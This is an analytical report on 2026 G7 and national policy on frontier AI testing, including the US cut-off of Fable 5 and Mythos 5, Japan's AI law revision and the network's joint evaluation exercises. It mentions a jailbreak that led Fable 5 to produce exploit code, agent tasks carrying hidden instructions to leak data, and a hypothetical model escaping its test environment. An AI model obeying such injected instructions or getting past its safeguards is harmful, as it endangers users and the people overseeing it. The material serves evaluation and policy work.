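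Lutnick also told CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". An official with these instructions could join a group writing a common test method, especially if the group started from an American draft, but would have to object once the group began to discuss what companies must do with the results.

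The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a similar position. It criticized "vague 'codes of conduct'" from international bodies, including the G7, and called for the United States to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". At the UN that September, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

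Even so, the United States kept signing international statements on AI. Kirton points out that Trump was present when G7 leaders made their AI commitments in 2018 and 2025, and agreed to all of them. The United States also endorsed the New Delhi declaration and the G7 ministers' text of May 2026. None of these statements gave another government any power over an American developer.

### A secret threshold

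Mythos made the administration more interested in testing. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to trusted partners, but some industry officials wanted 14 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

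On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with most of the six parts of common criteria, but only for hacking. Officials were to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The government helps choose those partners.

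Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order does not mention sharing them with foreign governments. An ally can therefore learn that the United States has a method and a threshold, but not what they are. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, his administration ended foreigners' access to two models by other means.

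### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for cyber defence. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

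The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could check it because most of the models it named were publicly available.

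Some observers suspected other motives for the order. According to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, some blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others saw the order as part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

The episode illustrates what happens without an agreed threshold. Before the release, the US government, AISI and private testers helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But the testers and the government had no public standard for whether a narrower jailbreak justified withdrawing a product. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

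Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun to draft such a standard. They propose scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The standard could supply part of the missing threshold, although companies are writing it and it covers only failures of safeguards.

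### "Trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met at Évian three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed wider access with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. They discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban. A diplomat said no statement on the idea was expected, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

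The allies were partly asking for access they had recently had. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies. French President Emmanuel Macron asked for wider access so that Europe could defend such infrastructure, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the ban showed a need to "build out and diversify", the Associated Press reported. Under Biden's abandoned rule, close allies would at least have known which group they were in, whereas Trump's order treated them like everyone else.

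The US government made its first exemptions on 26 June, when it let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5. The Business Times headline, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), describes them as American. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to expand the government's early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for tests. The other G7 members have not secured anything comparable through any G7 text.

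OpenAI had a similar experience. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The think tank argues that the "voluntary" scheme amounts to licensing, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate, since developers may comply with a request that has no legal force if it comes from an agency that has just used export controls.

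Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but chose not to publish it. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the UK didn't respond.

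The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether it bars sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently doesn't bar all such sharing, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, but that example involves only one developer and one experienced British institute. The ban is over, and foreigners can use Fable 5 again, but nothing public guarantees a G7 government early access to the next model or protects that government from another cut-off.

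### Why Washington needs a joint text less than others do

A joint text would mostly give the United States what it can already get. American law applies to the developers, wherever their customers are. Officials can ask for a model before release and can use export controls if the developer refuses. They can also test the best Chinese open models without anyone's permission, because the weights are public.

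Other G7 members have much less to bargain with. The UK's testers depend on developers' cooperation, and the EU's legal powers are of little use if Washington stops a model from reaching Europe. Canada and Japan have developers such as Cohere and Sakana AI, but they need American help to test the most capable models. A firm promise to share results would therefore be valuable to these members, but mostly a new obligation for the United States.

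The United States would still gain the use of tests such as AISI's Zero Energy, and it could hear about incidents from foreign governments, which will sometimes notice them first. Mutual recognition is probably the best offer the other members could make. If European regulators accepted tests that CAISI had supervised, American companies would repeat fewer tests. In return, Washington would have to show the Europeans how it ran the tests, which is difficult when the most important ones are classified.

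### Arguments for the American stance

American officials worry that testing will slow their companies down. If each G7 government wanted 30 days with a model in turn, a developer could wait half a year. Shared tests would shorten that wait. The US government's own improvisation also caused some of the most visible delays of 2026, when Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks and OpenAI had to postpone GPT-5.6's general release. A test with a published threshold and a fixed time limit would probably have been quicker, and companies could have planned for it.

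Trump gave competition with China as his reason for postponing the order, since the "lead" he wanted to protect is largely over Chinese developers. No G7 agreement would bind those developers, and the American framework doesn't reach them either. A policy consultant quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese models.

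But restrictions on American models can also help China. Five Democratic senators warned in August that unpredictable rules could push businesses and governments towards Chinese alternatives, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Brookings thought the June order undermined the administration's plan to export American AI. The rivalry with China is a good reason to avoid slow or erratic testing, and testing against common criteria could be quick and predictable.

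The fear of foreign regulation has some basis. The EU's AI Act leaves the choice of test methods open, so a method the G7 had called voluntary could become a legal expectation in the EU. But if the United States stayed out of the work on methods, it would lose influence over rules that American companies have to follow in Europe anyway. Kirton argues that those companies would rather have a coordinated G7 approach than eight sets of rules.

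The most convincing American argument is the one for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack, and a developer that knows the exact threshold could aim just below it. But this doesn't justify hiding everything. AISI publishes its token budgets and numbers of attempts, and governments that already exchange intelligence could exchange sensitive results privately. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use secret rules to favour one party or company. It gives only hypothetical examples, but outsiders can't rule out such abuse while the rules are secret.

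### A divided country

Several states want more from AI developers than the federal government does. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An American negotiator who objects to a European reporting duty may therefore be objecting to something American companies already do at home.

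The administration has also resisted state regulation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury also described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. A single federal law could make it easier for the United States to agree on criteria with other countries or leave it with very little to offer them, depending on what the law contained.

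Developers disagree with the administration too. After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit a leading company. The charge has some basis, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs.

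Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Congress may well press to see the secret framework, which the five senators had already asked the administration to replace with a public one. Passing new legislation is harder because Trump could veto it.

### The 2027 presidency

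The United States takes over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2027, and little is publicly known about its plans for AI. It will decide how much time to give to the work France leaves unfinished, including the proposed high-level group and the talks on comparing risk assessment frameworks. It could let both lapse by leaving them off the agenda. It could also use the year to promote American standards, and there is already a proposal for a US-led forum on them.

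The last American G7 presidency, in 2020, is mildly encouraging. Trump's first administration had been the only G7 government to stay out of the Global Partnership on AI, a French and Canadian initiative that it considered too bureaucratic. It joined in May 2020, and Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, presented the partnership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI. Officials could make a similar case for common cyber tests in 2027, but to make much progress they would probably have to tell their partners something about the NSA's classified threshold.

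## What do Japan and the other G7 members want?

Japan wants the G7 to keep building on the Hiroshima AI Process, which it started, and it has usually preferred flexible guidelines to binding rules. This puts it between the EU, which has a law, and the United States, which relies on voluntary agreements. But in November 2026 a Japanese government working group proposed legal safety duties for providers of the most capable models, including foreign ones. Among the other members, France and Canada have pushed hardest for new international arrangements, while the UK works mainly through close partners. Germany and Italy have done less on their own.

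### Why Japan prefers the middle

*人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), says the country needed an AI law because it lagged behind in developing and using AI and many of its people were anxious about the technology. Strict rules could make the lag worse, but having no rules would do nothing about the anxiety. The government therefore wanted to promote innovation and deal with risks in line with international guidelines, and it hoped the law would become a model for the world.

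Japan developed much of the international guidance itself. Two government advisory bodies, AI戦略会議 and AI制度研究会, had recommended combining existing laws with guidelines based on the Hiroshima Process. They also wanted Japan to lead the international debate and secure "interoperability", meaning that countries keep different rules but a company can use the same work to satisfy several of them.

In practice, acting as a bridge between the EU and the United States means making their approaches interoperable. The EU could keep its law and the United States its voluntary agreements, as long as both accepted the same kind of report or test. Japanese companies that build on American models and sell in Europe would benefit directly.

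Japan also gains when the G7 reuses its existing frameworks. As 春夏冬 points out, a new international body would start a new contest over its design and leadership, whereas Japan can carry over the Hiroshima framework unchanged. The French chair's October statement suited Japan in this respect because it based further cooperation on the Hiroshima Process and the May declaration.

This interest differs somewhat from an interest in better testing. The Hiroshima code barely covers test conditions, so a government that wanted common methods quickly might prefer to start from the Network's guidance or the EU's Code of Practice. Japan could reasonably answer that all seven members have already accepted the Hiroshima texts and could add a technical annex.

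### Japan's three offers and the Friends Group

At the G7 meeting on 20 October, Japan's internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii, said the Hiroshima Process had to respond nimbly to new risks. He said Japan would cooperate with other G7 members and the OECD on safety, including risk assessment and information sharing, and would use the Hiroshima Friends Group to spread G7 values around the world. Japan would also work with like-minded and developing countries to build an "ecosystem" of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

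Only the first offer directly concerns evaluation, and the published account doesn't mention any joint tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute could run them, since it already evaluates models and belongs to the Network. In November the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, said Japan would use the institute's expertise to deepen cooperation on risk assessment. He also wanted Japan to host an AI summit soon, which would give it a second chance to set the agenda.

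The Friends Group is a voluntary group of governments that support the spirit of the Hiroshima Process. It started in May 2024 and had 70 members (69 countries and the EU) by August 2026. A companion group for companies and other organisations had 52 members in October.

The process began with seven countries and now has seventy members, and the group could be used to spread common criteria if the G7 ever agreed on them. For now there is little about testing to spread, because a government can join without promising to test anything. 春夏冬 doubts that a wider membership alone will do much to get developers to report.

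The third offer is partly commercial. Japan has described the same ecosystem to Southeast Asian governments while promoting its own "vertical AI", built for particular industries, and "physical AI", such as robots. Japan has few frontier developers, so it has good reason to market its AI as trustworthy. But a buyer of factory robots needs quite different tests from a government worried about hacking.

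### What the 2025 law allows

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI law on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The law created a headquarters led by the prime minister, with every minister as a member, and required a national plan. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画骨子（案）の概要*, an outline of that plan, set the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

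The state's main tool is Article 16. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), it lets the government gather information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give companies guidance or advice. Under another article of the law, businesses that use AI must cooperate with government policy. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the guidance or advice, or for failing to cooperate.

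These powers are a poor fit for frontier models. The government can analyse a case once somebody has suffered harm, but testers try to find dangerous abilities before anyone is harmed. Experts advising the government asked whether it could demand a report when harm was only possible. One of them also noted that Japan's industry laws mostly regulate the use of AI, so nothing covers the stages when a developer is building and experimenting with a model.

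The growing risk of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Mythos led the Japanese government to revise its plan sooner than expected. It had drafted a new version by June 2026, six months after adopting the original. Officials wanted to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers on such risks, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

### The change of November 2026

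A Cabinet Office working group began to review the law on 28 October and circulated an outline of its conclusions on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) describes the outline in detail. The group proposed that providers of highly capable AI be legally required to take safety measures and to notify the state of serious harm.

One of the group's reasons was that some companies had not cooperated with a government investigation under Article 16. It didn't name the companies or the investigation. Their lack of cooperation is also awkward for Japan's international position, because the Hiroshima Process depends on companies choosing to cooperate.

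In February 2024, 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues had already asked, in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, whether Japan needed legal regulation of frontier models on top of the Hiroshima guidelines. They wrote as volunteers in a ruling-party project on AI, and three of the five now sit on the seven-member working group. The stricter option was already under discussion when Japan chose the lighter law in 2025.

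| | Law in force since 2025 | Working group's outline, 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | A general request to cooperate with government policy | A duty to take measures against the risks covered |
| Information | The government asks; companies may refuse | A duty to report serious harm and to answer the government's requests |
| State's powers | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, then orders |
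| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying an order |
| AI Safety Institute | Evaluates models | A larger role, not yet defined |

The working group calls the penalties "indirect". A company that neglected its safety measures would be penalized only if it then refused to report to the government or follow its instructions. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a company for breaching the duty itself. The Japanese version is easier on companies that make honest mistakes, but a developer could test poorly for months without any consequence if the government didn't ask it to report.

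### Which models and companies the proposal covers

The working group wanted to keep the new duties narrow. It found a strong need for binding law only where a highly capable AI system poses one of three specific risks: cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

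Because the list includes nuclear materials, Japan would probably have no trouble if a future G7 statement restored them.

The duties would fall on companies that offer AI as a service. The group would consider exempting systems built for one narrow purpose, and was reluctant to put the same duties on companies that only build another firm's model into their products. A foreign provider would be covered if people in Japan used its service to "a certain extent". *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press news report, says the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

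The main difficulty for Japan is enforcing its rules on foreign companies. Members of the working group warned that if Japan couldn't make these companies comply, the burden would fall mostly on Japanese ones. An order that drove an American provider out of the market would also hurt its Japanese customers, and the government still has to work out how to protect them, according to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), which relays a Kyodo News report.

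The outline doesn't give a capability threshold. Officials had shown the group the EU's computing-power threshold and California's, which is ten times higher (10²⁶ operations). But one member argued that developers would need less computing power over time, so Japan should also measure what models can do. If Japan takes that advice, it will need tests that a regulator could defend against a company's challenge. Common criteria would then meet a practical need, which Japan hardly had while its law consisted of guidance.

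The safety measures are just as undefined. The published outline does not require developers to test models before release or give the AI Safety Institute access to them, though the institute's larger role could later include that.

### When it could become law

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the amending bill. Officials want to finish the bill early and send it to the Diet, but Jiji gave no date. Kyodo had reported that the full reform plan was due by the end of the year. The government's wider programme suggests that the details will take longer, since 春夏冬 (2026), in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理*, expected work on stronger AI governance to take shape only in the new year. Japanese negotiators will therefore probably start 2027, under the American G7 presidency, with a plan but before the amendments become law.

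The size of the penalties is uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. Neither the working group's outline of 18 November nor Jiji's account of the bill gives figures. If Faisal is right, the fine would be trivial for a leading developer and far below the EU's maximum, so the inspections would probably matter more.

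### What the developers asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts were "insufficient" and supported binding rules for frontier developers, such as requirements to report incidents and to produce a risk report every six months. It also wanted every country to accept the same evaluation and report for each model, and suggested that a company's report under the Hiroshima Process should count towards its legal duties in Japan.

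This is close to a request for common criteria, since Japan could hardly accept an evaluation done for the EU without them. It would also make the Hiroshima questionnaire much more valuable, because companies would have a legal reason to answer it. Anthropic has an interest in this, since it would have less work to do. A regulator would need to check that the questionnaire asks for enough detail about the tests.

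Google asked Japan to avoid duties that apply before a model is released, and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. Under that rule, a company would not have to tell Japan about a model that escaped from a test environment in California and harmed nobody. Japan would then have few early warnings to share, and sharing them is the part of the October chair's statement that G7 members seemed to want most.

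SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted protection for trade secrets and equal treatment for foreign services. The working group covered both points and promised to seek consistency with other countries' rules. The companies may not have persuaded the group, since its members had raised the problem of foreign companies two weeks before the hearing.

### Is Japan still the soft-law member?

Japan's approach at home will become less voluntary if the Diet passes the bill. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the French-hosted meeting on 9 November that Japan was reviewing its AI law and related rules, so other governments know about the change. Negotiators who want to keep wording voluntary can no longer assume that Japan will help.

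Japan's approach still differs from the EU's, however. The working group wrote that regulating AI development or use as such was "not appropriate", and that the national policy of promoting both didn't need to change. Its plan for penalties would compel companies to cooperate, as in Europe, but give them more room to decide how to manage their risks.

There is also no public sign that Japan wants a binding international agreement. A country with a strict law can still prefer non-binding international texts, particularly if it can use them to fill in the law's details. In the next negotiation, Japan will probably try to keep the Hiroshima Process as the base, get firmer wording on incident reports, and make sure that no G7 threshold conflicts with the one it still has to choose. Japan is now closer to the EU than to the United States on incident reports and thresholds.

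Japan may also find it harder to act quickly than its proposals suggest. 春夏冬 notes that if the G7 creates the high-level group it discussed in October, Japan will have to decide in advance which ministries send people to it.

### France

France has used its presidency to bring dangerous capabilities back into G7 texts, but it also had to fit the subject into a broader agenda. According to the Japanese prime minister's office (首相官邸, *Ｇ７エビアン・サミット*, 2026), the theme of the leaders' lunch on AI was ensuring its "safe, rapid and efficient" adoption, so safety was included as a condition for using AI more.

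The Paris Call, which promised a common evaluation framework, came 20 days after the G7 chair's statement. France may have given up on getting such a promise from all seven members, or it may have wanted companies and states outside the G7 to take part. The second explanation fits the October statement better, because there the French chair recorded the G7's "unique role" in coordinating like-minded countries on the security of frontier models. France seems to want both forums, but from January it will chair neither the G7 nor its talks on comparing risk frameworks.

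### The UK and Canada

The UK has the largest government testing institute and early access to some models, so it can learn a lot about those models without a G7 text. It tends to work with selected partners, and it did not sign the 2025 Paris statement.

On 13 October the UK and Canada renewed a partnership on AI safety first announced in May 2024. According to the British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also work on standards that would let each country recognise security practices used in the other. They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, the two steps that would come closest to common testing.

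The partners plan to send sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States. This helps with the problem of secrecy, but France, Germany, Italy and Japan are outside Five Eyes. If the most useful test results are shared there, those four countries may get only the summaries, and the G7 members in Five Eyes will need a G7 arrangement less.

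Canada has also tried almost every other route. It signed both 2026 calls, proposed an international safety organisation, and brought together ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September. These choices make sense because Canada has strong AI researchers but much less testing experience than the UK, so it gains from nearly any arrangement in which others share their results.

The UK also plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. Working through the G20 would help with the biggest gap in the G7's membership, China, but would probably make it harder to agree on test methods.

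### Germany and Italy

Germany expressed its own position most clearly when Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed the September call. The president of the European Commission also signed, so Merz could have left the matter to the Commission. His decision to sign separately suggests that Germany is willing to support mandatory testing outside the EU as well.

Italy has been quieter, and its main contribution is still the Hiroshima reporting framework. It may be satisfied with voluntary reporting, or it may see little reason to negotiate separately when the EU's law already binds it and the EU represents it in the Network.

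## How far have government testers agreed on methods?

Government testers largely agree on how to run and record a simple automated test of an AI model. They agree much less on how to test agents (AI systems that use tools and take many steps by themselves), and they have set no shared thresholds. In their joint tests, institutes got different scores from the same model, sometimes because of a bug and sometimes because they had chosen to test it differently.

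### How the Network works

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members renamed it after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had also dropped from their names earlier that year.

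The Network has no authority over its members. They choose which joint tests to take part in and don't have to follow the guidance they write together. Much of their discussion takes place on the sidelines of academic conferences.

A member can still gain influence by doing the early work. The American agency NIST had drafted its own guide to automated tests, AI 800-2, and the Network based its first guidance on that draft. CAISI, the American testing body within NIST, hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. These efforts fit CAISI's instructions to promote American standards.

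The United States co-led the first joint testing exercise and helped to analyse part of the second, but it isn't listed as a participant in the third.

### The pilot of November 2024

American, British and Singaporean testers began with one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and three public benchmarks. They knew some of the benchmarks were too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to learn how to test together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

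On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans reported 96.4% correct, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and logs, and found that they had extracted the model's final answers in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

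SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers aren't in the text. The model scored 73.3 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its prompts, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. None of the teams had made a mistake. If a regulator had set a threshold of 80, the model would have passed only in the US test.

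Testers can close a gap like the one on GSM8K by sharing code. To close the gap on SQuAD2.0, they would have to agree in advance how much effort to put into elicitation, and the right amount depends on the test's purpose. A government worried about hacking wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model, whereas a company buying a chatbot mostly cares about ordinary use.

### Ten languages

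Only the American team ran the pilot's third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba. Singapore then led a second exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards work in other languages. The Network summarised the results in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account.

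Nine members took part in testing Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with up to 699 prompts in each. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran all the tests, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. On average, one model answered acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English.

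Scoring caused much of the trouble. A third AI model judged every answer, and then people who knew the language checked its judgments. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful information.

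In the Japanese team's tests, one model's failure rate was about 10% when an AI judge marked its answers and about 20% when human reviewers did. The model gave 400 answers to a set of prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property. The AI judge marked 41 as unacceptable, and the human reviewers marked those 41 and another 40.

Human reviewers also disagreed. When the model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright enforcement, the French reviewer thought the details were specific enough to act on, but the English reviewer did not. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, found that some prompts no longer tested malicious use once it judged the answers under Canadian law. Machine translation into Cantonese also kept slipping into Mandarin.

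Despite these problems, the model really had given a different answer in more than 80% of the cases where the English verdict differed from the verdict in another language. A government that tested only in English, or relied only on an AI judge, could easily overestimate a model's safeguards.

The same exercise had a smaller part on hacking. The UK ran Mistral Large on a public benchmark and a French one, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 100 messages per attempt. This time members agreed on the prompts at the start, which saved time later, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

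### Agents

In July 2025 the Network published the results of a third exercise, its largest so far. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks. Two agents tried 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others looked harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send somebody's data to a stranger. On average, one agent passed 46% of the tasks and the other passed 23%.

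Those pass rates don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it couldn't use its tools. When tested in English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. A score that mixes safety with competence would be a poor basis for a threshold, and Seah and colleagues suggest reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of scenario.

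AI judges also did worse at grading agents than at grading chat answers. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Sometimes an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human reviewers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

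The UK led the work on hacking, running two open models on 119 tasks with Australia and the EU's AI Office. All three teams started from the same conditions, with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each varied different settings. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the AI Office's part.

Most of the changes mattered less than the testers had expected, and the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, worsened the performance of only one model. The report's closing summary names the wrong model for this result.

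Doubling the token budget to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Turning that result into a rule would have been a mistake, because by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was still improving after 100 million tokens on AISI's cyber range. Seah and colleagues recommend finding the point where extra tokens stop helping a comparable model and setting the limit beyond it. Governments could agree on that procedure instead of renegotiating a number every few months.

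Some tasks were faulty. In one, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. On one benchmark, signs of trouble with the test environment appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other model's. The models could often have worked around these problems. However, if every institute uses the same faulty task, their results will be wrong even though they match.

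### How attempt limits change a score

On one of the two hacking benchmarks, a model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others. For tasks like these, the score depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets and how testers count them.

Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 100 tasks. The model always solves 30 of them, never solves another 30, and has a 20% chance of solving each of the remaining 40 on any one attempt.

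Institute A allows one attempt per task. It can expect 30 successes from the easy tasks and 8 from the uncertain ones (20% of 40), so it reports a pass rate of about 38%.

Institute B allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of solving an uncertain task is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. That adds roughly 36 successes to the 30 easy ones, so Institute B reports about 66%.

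| Attempts allowed, with one success enough | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 66% |

Both institutes are right, but at a 50% threshold they would disagree about whether the model had crossed it. Institute A measures how often the model succeeds on a single try, which matters if an attacker would be caught after one failure. Institute B's figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying.

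The counting rule matters as much as the number of attempts. If Institute B reported its average success rate across ten attempts, it would also get about 38%. Others can calculate either figure if an institute publishes the outcome of every attempt, but they can't work out Institute B's result from Institute A's single attempt. The best common rule might be to make several attempts and publish all the outcomes. In the agent exercise, the uncertainty in the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts.

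### Who does the testing

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) counted three published joint exercises as of November 2026. The full papers on the second and third came out in January, but no exercise from 2026 seems to have been published.

Adan and colleagues compared members' roles in the exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran their own tests in at least one exercise. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running a model, but both translated and scored answers, and Kenya also wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing.

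The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger part. Dividing the work is sensible when nine institutes share one project, but an institute that has never run the test has to rely on the lead institute's result. This is a particular problem for Kenya, because the AI judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

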